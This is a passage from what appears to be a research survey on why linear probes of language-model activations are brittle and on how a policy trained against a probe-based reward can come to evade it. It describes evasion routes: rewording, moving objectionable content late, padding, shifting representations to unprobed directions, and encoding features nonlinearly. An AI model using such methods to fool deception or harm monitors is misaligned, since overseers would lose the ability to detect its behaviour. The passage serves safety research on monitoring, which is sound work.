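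Filtering the data gives limited protection. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When each pixel could change by up to 3/255 of its range, the classifier trained on filtered data classified 42.2% of adversarial images correctly, compared with 3.7% for a standard one. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 2.0%, evidently because it had still learned brittle patterns, while an adversarially trained classifier reached 61.6%.

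### Training on relabelled images

A second experiment tests whether non-robust features are useful on their own.

1. Train a standard classifier.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to another one.
3. Alter the pixels slightly until the classifier assigns the image to its target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "horse".
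5. Train a new classifier on these pictures alone and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

The table shows Ilyas and colleagues' accuracies on ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and from Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
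| Altered images, target classes set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result in the last row is the most surprising. The fixed rule consistently pairs the visible content of the training pictures with the wrong class, so a classifier that learned that content would be wrong about almost every ordinary image. The classifier instead reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so the altered pixels contained patterns that predict the correct class in untouched photographs.

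The random targets give weaker evidence. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, noted that a small alteration can also slightly strengthen a visible, robust feature, and that a classifier can learn from this when no other visible feature correlates with the label. He trained a linear classifier on the CIFAR-10 pictures with random targets, using only provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary images. The same method reached 6.8% with the fixed rule, which is worse than guessing, so leakage can't explain the original fixed-rule result.

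Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the altered pixels aren't needed. He trained a CIFAR-10 classifier briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new classifier trained only on these mistakes labeled 49.7% of ordinary images correctly. Wallace's explanation is that the mistakes carry information about the first classifier, which the second partly reconstructs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this description and argue that it supports their own view. If the first classifier labels a horse on grass "frog", the second can learn to associate green with frogs, but this helps on new photographs only because green is a useful clue.

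*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a counterexample that is harder for this view to explain. Nakkiran searched for altered images that fooled one classifier but not ten others trained in the same way, and the search succeeded 98.6% of the time. These images fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard adversarial images of the same strength. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, accuracy on ordinary images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% with standard adversarial images. The altered pixels contained nothing useful, so the new classifier had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

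Overfitting can cause such bugs, as Nakkiran calls them. He trained a network to tell black images from white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A robust solution to this task can tolerate changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But after the network had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 could flip its classification of almost every test image.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so a classifier with every bug removed would still be vulnerable. Crawford and colleagues' measurements support both sides. They trained four copies of each classifier from different random starting points and counted an adversarial image as a bug if the copies' answers barely changed. When pixels could change by 3/255, about 40% of the successful adversarial images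 were bugs by their loosest threshold. At 8/255, only 0.2% were. Flipping, cropping or slightly rotating the image returned 86% of bugs to the correct class, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial images stayed misclassified.

The classifiers in these experiments were all trained on labels from start to finish, whereas a language model learns from unlabelled text and only the probe learns from labels. That difference could matter, because Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features were of little use to image models trained without labels, such as models that learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture. They call these features shortcuts tied to one way of training. If the same is true of predicting the next token, which they did not study, a language model would be less likely to compute brittle clues to truth or harm. Probes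 might still be unsafe, since the image models trained without labels were still easy to fool.

### Features that share directions

Superposition offers a reason why a feature might be brittle inside a network. A model whose activations have 4,096 numbers can represent more than 4,096 features if only a few are active at once, but their directions can't then all be at right angles. If feature i has direction fᵢ, of length 1, and strength aᵢ, the activation is h = Σ aᵢfᵢ. Reading it along the truth direction f_t gives

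f_t·h = a_t + Σ aᵢ(fᵢ·f_t), summed over all features except truth.

The sum is interference from unrelated features. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016. Suppose a_t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and 100 other features are active with strength 1. If their overlaps with f_t have random signs, the interference is about 0.16 in size and the reading is still correct. If all the overlaps are negative, the interference is about −1.6, which is enough to make a true statement read as false. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument uses the same arithmetic, with coordinates instead of features.

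*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) linked superposition to adversarial examples using very small networks that compress many features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. With changes limited to a tenth of the average input's length, the networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that these perturbations were constructed analytically. The 2022 paper also leaves open how far superposition is responsible for adversarial examples in practice.

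In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, and controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often the features were active. With the original kind of perturbation, vulnerability and features per dimension had a correlation of 0.99. A more standard gradient-based search gave the same general trend, except for a dip where features had settled into opposite pairs. When they trained the networks on adversarial inputs, superposition fell, and the average interference between features was about half that in the ordinary networks they compared. In these small networks, then, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other.

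The evidence from full-sized networks is weaker because researchers can't directly set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In ResNet18, an image classifier, the activations of more robust versions were easier to reconstruct, as expected if fewer features shared the space. Adversarial images activated an average of 351 dictionary features at the last stage, compared with 126 for ordinary images. Both results fit the theory, but Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that adversarial examples may also have other causes and that they can't measure how much superposition contributes.

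Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested a more specific prediction. If interference causes the errors, the overlaps between class directions should determine which perturbation works best. In small networks, the perturbations found by search had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with those calculated from the overlaps. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. In a CIFAR-10 image classifier, the overlaps predicted the attack pattern well when the last layer had two dimensions (correlation 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it. Their main results concern a network's final layer, where the class directions are known, but most probes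 read middle layers, where researchers must first discover the features.

Superposition may partly explain why unfamiliar wording makes probes less accurate. Logistic regression can adjust a probe's direction to cancel interference from features that vary in the training data, but the data provides no signal for cancelling interference from features that never appear there, such as those for archaic grammar or rare words. A probe trained on plain statements about cities could therefore be accurate on similar statements but misclassify one in which an odd phrase activates such features. This could happen without any change in the model's representation of truth, though no experiment described here isolates this effect.

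### From pixels to permitted edits

Ilyas and colleagues' definitions also apply to probes if x is a text and Δ(x) is the set of texts it can be changed into without changing the property being probed. A probe's score is a feature. It is useful if it predicts the label on ordinary text, and robustly useful if it still does so when each text is replaced by the version in Δ(x) that most hurts the prediction.

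Testing a probe on typical edits doesn't measure its worst-case performance. Suppose a probe gives five permitted wordings of a true statement scores of 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, where a positive score means "true". The average is 1.4, and a test that picks a wording at random will find the probe right 80% of the time. The robust definition counts only the lowest score, −1. Haller and colleagues' alterations and David and colleagues' typing errors were samples of permitted wordings, so their results describe typical performance and set only an upper limit on worst-case performance.

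The definitions also separate this explanation from the view that probes learn a correlate. A correlate such as phrasing may stop predicting the label as soon as the data come from a new source, whereas a useful non-robust feature keeps predicting it in ordinary data of the same kind and fails only when something changes the feature. Wang and colleagues' probes and David and colleagues' probes both missed most harmful texts in unseen datasets. Nobody had altered those texts, so the theory of non-robust features doesn't explain these failures. It better fits cases where a probe does well on new text but fails on particular wordings, as when one rare word made Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reject a true statement about Kevin Durant.

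Probes can also overfit, because they often have more weights than training examples. Tsatsos trained on all 450 XSTest prompts for his independent tests, using activations with at least 3,584 coordinates. A linear boundary can separate 450 points in that many dimensions under any labelling, even a random one, unless some of the points line up in an unusual way. Tsatsos penalised large weights, which limits overfitting but doesn't prevent it. David and colleagues had about 41 times as many texts as coordinates, and small errors still lowered their linear probe's detection rate, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to have caused that loss.

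Nakkiran objects that on Ilyas and colleagues' definitions every dataset has non-robust features, because each robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. For example, if no ordinary text varies along some direction v, adding a huge multiple of v to a probe's weights w changes every ordinary score by the same constant. With its offset adjusted to cancel that constant, the new probe scores ordinary text exactly as before, but even a tiny movement along v would change its score greatly. This matters only if some text can cause such a movement.

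### What the accounts predict about probes

The accounts differ on three questions that experiments with probes could answer.

| Account | Do inputs that fool one probe fool others? | Does robust training cost accuracy on ordinary text? | Can a new probe learn from relabelled altered texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes add up | Yes, to the extent that the probe directions agree | Little, if the classes are far apart | No clear prediction |
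| Useful non-robust features | Yes, even across training sets and models | Yes, because the probe gives up useful patterns | Yes |
| Bugs in one probe | Rarely | No, and accuracy may improve | No |
| Superposition | Yes, where models arrange their features alike | Yes, mainly if the model itself must give up features | Yes, if the interfering features are useful |

When two linear probes use the same activations, shifting an activation along one probe's direction changes the other's score in proportion to the cosine between their directions. Based on David and Fomin's cosines for Gemma, a shift along the direction for one kind of attack would change the score for another kind 18% as much as an equal shift along that kind's own direction without a suffix, and 90% as much with a suffix that asks for a label. A change that helps probes generalise could therefore also give them the same weak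 points.

Stevinson and colleagues' experiments on small networks suggest that adversarial inputs transfer between models more often when the models arrange their features similarly. When the input features were uncorrelated, networks trained from different starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of adversarial inputs transferred. When strong correlations forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred. Language models learn from similar text, which should push them towards similar arrangements. Tsatsos found that distillation and instruction tuning rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees (a cosine of 0.82 to 0.96). His probes still worked afterwards, and their weaknesses may well have persisted too.

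But he tested whether probes transfer, and there appears to be no published test of whether the inputs that fool them do. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, whose harmless rewrites fooled probes on all seven of their models. They had not designed the rewrites to fool any particular probe, and the probes were trained on the same data, so a correlate that all the probes learned from that data would explain the result equally well.

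Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary inputs. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 94.1% to 87.8%. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that it reduced the error rate slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Accuracy may have fallen in the first case because the classifier had to abandon a useful pattern, and risen in the second because the classifier overfit less.

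Robust training is unusually simple for a linear probe, because the worst change has an exact formula. With a label y of +1 or −1 and a score s, the ordinary logistic regression loss is log(1 + exp(−y·s)). The worst change of size ε to every coordinate turns it into

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y·s)).

Minimising this loss for a range of values of ε and plotting accuracy on ordinary text would show how much accuracy a probe loses when it is made robust in activation space. David and colleagues' retrained probe lost no accuracy on clean messages, but this doesn't settle the question because they trained it on random errors. Goodfellow and colleagues' comparison shows that results with random noise can be a poor guide to the worst case.

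The relabelling experiment needs a different design to be informative about linear probes. In the direct version, researchers would edit true statements until a probe scored them as false, label them "false", do the reverse with false statements, and train a new probe on the results. The original probe would therefore agree with all the new labels. Engstrom and colleagues point out that d + 1 points labelled consistently with a linear classifier in d dimensions can be enough to recover it, so roughly 4,097 statements might be enough for Llama-3.1-8B. The new probe could then do well on ordinary statements by reproducing the old one, even if the edits contained no useful pattern.

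Training the new probe on another model's activations would avoid this, since the old probe's direction has no meaning in that model. If the new probe then classified ordinary statements accurately, that would suggest that the edits carried patterns that both models represent and that predict truth. An accuracy well below one half would suggest bugs, because the new probe would have learned the statements' actual truth with the labels reversed. Haller and colleagues also trained new probes on altered statements, but with the correct labels, so their results show whether truth is still readable after an edit but not what the edit added.

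### How much of activation space text can reach

An attacker can adjust every number an image classifier receives, but can only edit text by choosing tokens from a fixed list. Llama 3 8B has about 128,000 tokens, so each choice carries about 17 bits, while an activation of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) makes this comparison and confirms that changing activations directly gives far more control over a model's output than changing tokens. Nearly all possible activations correspond to no text, and edits that preserve the property being probed can reach even fewer of them. A probe may therefore have weak points in activation space that no text will ever reach.

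A rough calculation shows how much protection a probe gets when an attacker can only reword the text. Suppose a short statement has 15,000 permitted rewordings, and each moves the activation by the same distance in an independent random direction. The largest of the 15,000 changes in score would be about four times the typical one. Moving the activation the same distance along the probe's weight vector w would change the score by 64 times the typical amount, so the largest change from rewording is only about a sixteenth of the largest possible at that distance.

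Long texts offer less protection. A text might have 100 words, each with five acceptable versions whose effects on the score are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.01. Choosing versions at random would typically shift the score by about 0.1, while choosing the worst version of every word would shift it by about 1.16. The ratio, about 12, grows with the square root of the length and reaches 23 at 400 words. Many small changes add up, as they do across pixels. The calculation assumes that the effects of separate edits add, which David and colleagues found to be roughly true of two typos. Because a typo's disturbance fades quickly, only the last few choices would affect the score of a probe that reads one position. If the probe averages over the whole text, every choice would affect the score, though each would count for less.

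Theories of adversarial examples concern changes that are tiny in the classifier's input space, but a small edit to a text can cause a large change in the activations that a probe reads. For example, misspelling "France" as "Crance" moved the final activation by three-quarters of its length. A probe can fail after a change that large without being unusually sensitive to small ones. Training it to withstand small displacements in every direction would include many that no text can cause, and might not protect it against the large displacements caused by changing a single letter.

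Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, come close to testing this gap. They searched for single-token changes that would alter the features a sparse autoencoder extracts from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. In most settings, the extracted features changed substantially, although the models' activations did not change notably. A small change in activations limits how far a linear probe's score can move, so a probe with a reasonable margin should have given the same classification after these edits. By contrast, an autoencoder that keeps only the strongest features can replace one feature with another after a slight shift. But the search targeted the autoencoder, and a search targeting a probe might have selected different tokens.

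Optimised inputs have nevertheless defeated harmfulness probes, including those of Kramár and colleagues, so the limits on which activations text can produce are not enough to protect a probe from a determined search. It is less clear whether these inputs exploit accidents of one particular probe or patterns that really do predict harm, and the remedy depends on which it is. More training examples, or a vote among several independently trained probes, should remove many accidents, but would not remove a brittle pattern that every probe learns because it helps predict harm.

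## How much of a probe-based reward a policy can exploit

Training a model on a probe's score runs a search similar to the one used to find adversarial inputs, even if nobody intends it. The model being trained, called the policy, writes many responses. The probe supplies some or all of the reward for each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more common. If a response scores well only because the probe is wrong, the update reinforces it just as strongly as a response whose high score is correct.

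### Training as an unintended search

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) describes this process for a probe that detects deception. Suppose the policy sometimes deceives in a way that sets off the probe and occasionally, by chance, in a way that doesn't. The reward didn't create the undetected kind, but training makes that kind more common because it escapes the penalty. A response that only partly evades the probe avoids part of the penalty, so training can also reach full evasion in small steps.

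How quickly a policy learns to exploit the probe depends on how often it already produces the response that the probe misreads. If a policy chooses between two responses and picks the misread one with probability p, the average update to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference in reward. The update at p = 1% is about 1/25 as large as at p = 50%, so an exploit can spread slowly for a long time and then quickly become dominant. If p is one in a billion, a training run of a million responses has about a 0.1% chance of producing the misread response at all, and nothing reinforces that response directly until it appears.

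None of this requires the policy to know that the probe exists. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "circumvention" because the more common term, "obfuscation", suggests an intent to conceal.

### Three channels

The attack surface of a probe-based reward is the set of ways a policy can improve the probe's score without improving the property the probe is meant to measure. Its size depends on which model's activations the probe scores (the reader model) and on whether training sends gradients through the probe.

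Fel and colleagues show this with a formula. Let z_t be the probe's score for an unwanted concept at token t of a response τ, and let ρ be a function that turns the score into a cost. The response's total cost is

C(τ) = Σ γ^(t−1) ρ(z_t), summed over its tokens,

where γ is at most 1 and can make later tokens count for less. Training tries to lower the average cost over the responses that the policy π writes to a prompt x. The gradient of this average with respect to the policy's weights θ has two terms:

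E[C(τ) ∇log π(τ | x)] + E[Σ γ^(t−1) ρ′(z_t) ∇z_t].

In the first term, ∇log π(τ | x) is the change in the weights that would make the response τ more likely. Multiplying it by the cost and stepping in the opposite direction makes higher-cost responses less likely relative to lower-cost ones. The cost enters only as a number, so this term contains no information about how the probe computed it.

The second term holds the text fixed. ∇z_t is the change in the policy's weights that would raise the probe's score for a token already written, and ρ′(z_t) is how much the penalty rises with the score. Stepping in the opposite direction lowers the score of the same text by changing its activations. For a linear probe, this pushes each activation along −w. The second term is also far more informative than the first, which gets one number per response, because it specifies a change to every coordinate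 of every activation the probe reads.

Engineers can remove the second term by detaching the score, or treating it as a constant when computing the gradient. If the reader is a frozen copy of the starting model, the term is zero anyway, because changing the policy's weights doesn't change how the copy scores a given text.

| Reader model | Gradients through the probe | How the policy can lower its cost |
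|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | No | Write different text |
| The policy itself | No | Write different text, helped by drift in its own activations |
| The policy itself | Yes | Write different text, or give the same text different activations |

The middle row is the hardest to assess. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) summarises a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues that ordinary reward updates put no direct pressure on a policy to produce the same text with different activations. If a policy writes the same response twice between updates, both copies have the same activations and get the same reward, so the update can't favour one over the other. But the same weights produce both the text and the activations, so the activations drift as the policy changes. If the drift happens to lower the score of some dishonest phrasing, later updates will reinforce that phrasing.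 A frozen reader prevents this because each text keeps the score it had at the start.

Even with a frozen reader, the policy can exploit how the penalty combines tokens. A plain sum favours short responses. If later tokens are discounted with γ = 0.9, the 50th token counts only 0.6% as much as the first, so the policy can avoid almost all of the penalty by moving objectionable content towards the end. Averaging over tokens lets the policy dilute objectionable content with harmless padding. Harmless code had this effect on the averaging probes that Kramár and colleagues tested. Fel and colleagues note that the choice between a sum, an average and a maximum affects how easily a policy can evade the probe.

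### One direction among thousands

When gradients flow through the probe, training can change the policy's activations in any direction, but the probe's score depends only on their component along w. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions, they can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. The policy could therefore shift its representation of harmfulness from w to one of these other directions. The probe's score would fall, but the policy would still compute whether a request is harmful and could act on the result.

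Fel and colleagues analysed how this happens in a two-layer linear network. They removed the direction that carried an unwanted feature and kept it blocked as training continued. The network immediately began to encode the feature again, along the direction its output layer already used for legitimate features. The initial rate of regrowth was proportional to how much the feature helped with the task. They also trained an image classifier to tell land birds from water birds without relying on the background. When they penalised one fixed direction, the classifier moved its representation of the background to another. In both cases the task still rewarded using the feature. If nothing in training rewards a concept, there is no such pressure to encode it again.

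An obvious remedy is to refit the probe to the changed model and train against the new probe. In a very small network with one nonlinear layer on each side of the blocked direction, the outcome depended on how often Fel and colleagues refitted the probe. With 20 or more training steps between refits, the network rebuilt a linear encoding each time, and a linear probe could explain at least 90% of the variance in the unwanted feature. With ten steps or fewer, a linear probe could explain at most 1.4%, but a small neural network used as a probe could still recover the feature almost perfectly. The original network's accuracy also stayed at 80%, while any model that doesn't use the feature can reach at most 65%.

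The network had kept the feature as a product with another feature. Suppose the unwanted feature x and a legitimate feature c are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the network stores only xc. The stored value averages zero whether x is +1 or −1, so no linear probe can read x from it. A later nonlinear layer that also has c can recover x, because xc·c = x. This result is from a single run of a toy network, but it shows how repeated training against refitted probes could eventually defeat linear probes in general.

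### Control through activations and through text

Fort measured in 2023 how much control over a model's output its activations give, using models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. He chose a random sequence of output tokens, then used gradient descent to find a vector that would force the model to produce exactly that sequence when added to the activations of the first few input tokens. The longest sequence he could force at least half the time followed a simple law:

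t_max = κ f a / n,

where a is the number of input tokens whose activations he changed, f is the fraction of coordinates he could change in each, n is the number of different contexts in which the same vector had to work, and κ is a constant for each model. The smallest model in the Pythia family has 512 numbers per activation and κ ≈ 24, so about 21 coordinates controlled each output token. Across five Pythia models, the figure ranged from about 15 to 24. In some experiments the altered activations dictated up to about 1,000 output tokens. The vectors worked equally well with up to 100 unrelated tokens between the altered activations and the output.

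Later work fit even more into a single vector. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trained input vectors that each let a language model reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens.

Changing text gave much weaker control than changing activations. In the smallest Pythia model, Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to force one output token, which makes a replaced token about 200 times less powerful than a fully controlled activation. This is mainly because choosing a token gives far fewer bits of control than setting a whole activation. Per bit, text was more effective, since controlling one bit of output took about 8 bits of text, compared with 22 bits of activations.

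When a frozen reader scores a policy, the policy can influence the probe only through text, which gives it far less control than changing the activations directly. Even so, a response of several hundred tokens probably offers enough choice to fool a probe. The probe's verdict is a single bit, and at Fort's rate one freely chosen token would control about two bits, though this is a loose extrapolation because Fort was forcing a model's output, not a probe's score. The policy's text must also make sense and score well on the rest of the reward, and training must find wording that fools the probe. Fort tried all 50,000 tokens at each position, whereas a policy mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability.

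### Picking the best of 1,000 responses

The simplest way to optimise against a probe is to sample many responses and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the probe's score is this quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected response scores about 4.6 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the scores, so on average about 2.3 of this is quality and the rest is error.

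The score overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two, but selecting by it still raises quality. Choosing by true quality would have given a response of quality 3.2. With a million samples, the winner would score 6.9, and its quality would rise to 3.4. A probe whose errors have twice the standard deviation does worse. The best of 1,000 then scores 7.2, but only 1.4 of that is quality. Under these assumptions, selecting from more samples never makes the chosen response worse.

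In practice, policies often exploit imperfect rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimised against an imperfect reward model, a model trained to predict human preferences. Beyond some point, further optimisation could lower the score from a second, more reliable reward model. This overoptimisation occurred both with reinforcement learning and with picking the best of many samples. The finding is relevant to probes because many reward models are a language model with a linear layer on its final activations, much like a probe on the last layer.

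One way to get this result is for bad responses to have more variable scores than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for correct and wrong answers whose scores are normally distributed with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, selection helps at first and then hurts. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

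n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)) samples.

If the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 2, n* is only about 7. A deception probe could easily have this weakness, since deception takes many forms and the probe's training set will contain only some of them. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses responses with known outcomes to check for such errors among high scores and to limit the number of samples.

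Reinforcement learning can also raise a probe's score much more than picking the best of 1,000 samples can. In the earlier example of a 100-word text with five acceptable versions of each word, the best of 1,000 random versions of the text would raise the score by about 0.32, while the text with the best version of every word would raise it by 1.16. The chance of sampling that text is one in 5¹⁰⁰, but reinforcement learning can approach it gradually because each update makes the words that tend to raise the score slightly more common.

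### Rare errors and the penalty on drift

The outcome is very different if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for x above 1. Among 1,000 responses, the largest error will typically be about 38, while the highest quality is still about 3. The winner is then almost always the response with the largest error, and its quality is barely above average.

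The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is a penalty on drift from the starting model. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(z)/π₀(z)) over the new policy's responses, where π₀(z) and π(z) are the probabilities of response z before and after training. With a penalty of strength λ on this quantity, the best policy for a reward r is

π(z) ∝ π₀(z) exp(r(z)/λ).

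In the example with normally distributed errors, this raises average quality and average error by the same amount, 1/λ. A weaker penalty therefore gives better responses and a more inflated score.

With heavy-tailed errors, the KL penalty can fail completely. Under the 1/x² rule, errors above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that raises the probability of such responses to 0.1% increases its average reward by more than 1,000, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.02. The other 99.9% of its responses are no better than before. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can achieve arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty with almost no gain in true quality. It also proves that when the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the best policy does improve quality, and the improvement can be arbitrarily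 large if the penalty is weak enough.

Picking the best of n samples limits this kind of failure because it makes any response at most n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of reward distributions, the reward from this method grows no faster than a power of log n.

A linear probe can't make an error of a million on ordinary activations, because its score can't exceed ‖w‖ times the length of the activation, plus the offset b. Many reward schemes also squeeze the score into a range from 0 to 1. The realistic danger is a rare response whose error is large compared with the usual differences between scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses, which have starting probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%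 and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

| Penalty strength λ | Probability of the rare response | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
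| 1 | 2% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward rises in every row, but quality peaks and then falls below its starting level. At first, training mostly shifts probability from the mediocre response to the good one, since both are common. As the penalty weakens, the rare response's slightly higher reward outweighs its low starting probability. The reward alone doesn't show the decline in quality, so choosing λ requires a separate measure of quality.

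### Whether a reward must withstand the worst case

Researchers disagree about how much these dangers matter for probes. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a proxy that looks nearly right will break down under enough optimisation, so an approximate measure is not good enough for training a powerful system. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has a similar concern, and says developers should train a model only on its final output. He calls training on the tools they use to examine how it produced that output "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes quotes this rule and an earlier argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

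Byrnes agrees with both of them about straightforward training of language models. He makes an exception for a hypothetical system that, unlike a language model, stores beliefs and desires separately, as he thinks the brain does. A reward computed from the beliefs would change only the desires, so it would not directly distort the beliefs that the probe reads.

Mowshowitz's rule is based both on the risk of exploitation and on the concern that a probe can no longer serve as an independent check once developers have trained against it. Even if the probe worked well as a reward, they would need another way to confirm that.

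Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, rejects the idea that values must be correct for every possible input. In his view, an agent that wants something has no reason to search for situations that would fool its own judgement, so errors that only such a search would find may never matter. As an analogy, suppose an image generator makes 10,000 pictures of faces, and a classifier picks the five it scores as most face-like. Those five will probably look like real faces. Some meaningless pattern of pixels would score even higher, but the generator almost never produces such patterns.

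Turner's argument is about how an agent makes plans, and it only partly applies to training on a probe. Training can reinforce a response that the probe misclassifies even if the policy is honest and isn't trying to fool the probe. The argument does apply in that training can reinforce only responses the policy actually produces. This protection can weaken, because each update changes what the policy is likely to produce next. A response that had a one in a billion chance at the start may become common after a series of small steps, provided that each step earns more reward than the last.

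Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, treats the dispute over training on model internals as an empirical question. He notes that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and sees no reason in principle to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for activations. His main argument is that gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution. If a policy can do well on a task only by fooling the probe, the probe must be very robust, but if the policy can also do well honestly, fooling the probe only has to be harder than being honest.

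Nanda thinks that training without gradients through the probe is less risky, though it could still break the probe. He worries more about regularly retraining the probe, because this pressures the model to become unreadable to any probe of that kind. Fel and colleagues later saw this happen in their toy network when they refitted the probe often.

One commenter on the post argued that if bad behaviour disappears after training against a model's internals, developers can't tell whether it has stopped or only become invisible. Nanda replied that interpretability includes many tools, so other kinds of probe might still work after one has failed. Another commenter expected training with reinforcement learning to do more damage than training with gradients through the probe, because it would teach the model to evade many probes instead of just one. The first commenter also warned that AI companies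 will adopt a useful technique unless somebody has already shown that it hides bad behaviour.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that developers may train on any proxy, including a probe, as long as they keep other measures that are uncorrelated with it. Probes trained on different data or at different layers might serve as those other measures, but nobody yet knows how strongly their errors are correlated. If they all rely on the same pattern in the text, a policy that learns to avoid that pattern will fool them all.

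The two sides would expect different results from experiments.

| Experiment | If strong optimisation finds any gap | If only errors that training reaches matter |
|---|---|---|
| Train for longer, or with a weaker penalty on drift | The probe's score keeps improving while independent measures get worse | Both level off, if the policy can score well honestly |
| Remove the honest way to earn a high reward | Evasion appears sooner, but would have appeared anyway | Evasion goes from rare to common |
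| Freeze the reader model | Evasion continues through the text | Evasion is rare if natural text seldom fools the probe |
| Test the trained model with a refitted probe | It fails too, once training has gone on long enough | It usually works, unless training also used refitted probes |

The most informative experiment for settling the dispute would give the policy an honest way to score well, train it far beyond the point where the probe's score stops improving much, and judge the results with a measure not used in training. The policy needs an honest option because both sides expect evasion without one, and the run must be long because both sides expect bad behaviour to fall at first. Evasion in such a run would count strongly against Nanda's main argument. A run without evasion would be weaker evidence against Wentworth, who could reply that a longer run or a more capable policy would have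 learned to evade the probe.

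## What happened when a probe supplied the main safety signal

Three research groups have trained language models with a probe as the main signal of toxicity, harmfulness or dishonesty. In some runs the probe's score improved but the model kept misbehaving, while in others harmful answers almost disappeared. The outcome depended on how training used the score and on whether the probe stayed accurate as the model's activations changed.

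### Choosing training examples by probe score

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter Google model with no alignment training, reply to toxic comments from online discussions. A text classifier rated 23% of its replies toxic. Their probe was a logistic regression trained on the average activation over each of 500 replies, with labels from the classifier.

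For each of 10,000 prompts, the untrained model wrote five replies. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, y⁺, and the reply with the highest became the rejected one, y⁻. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

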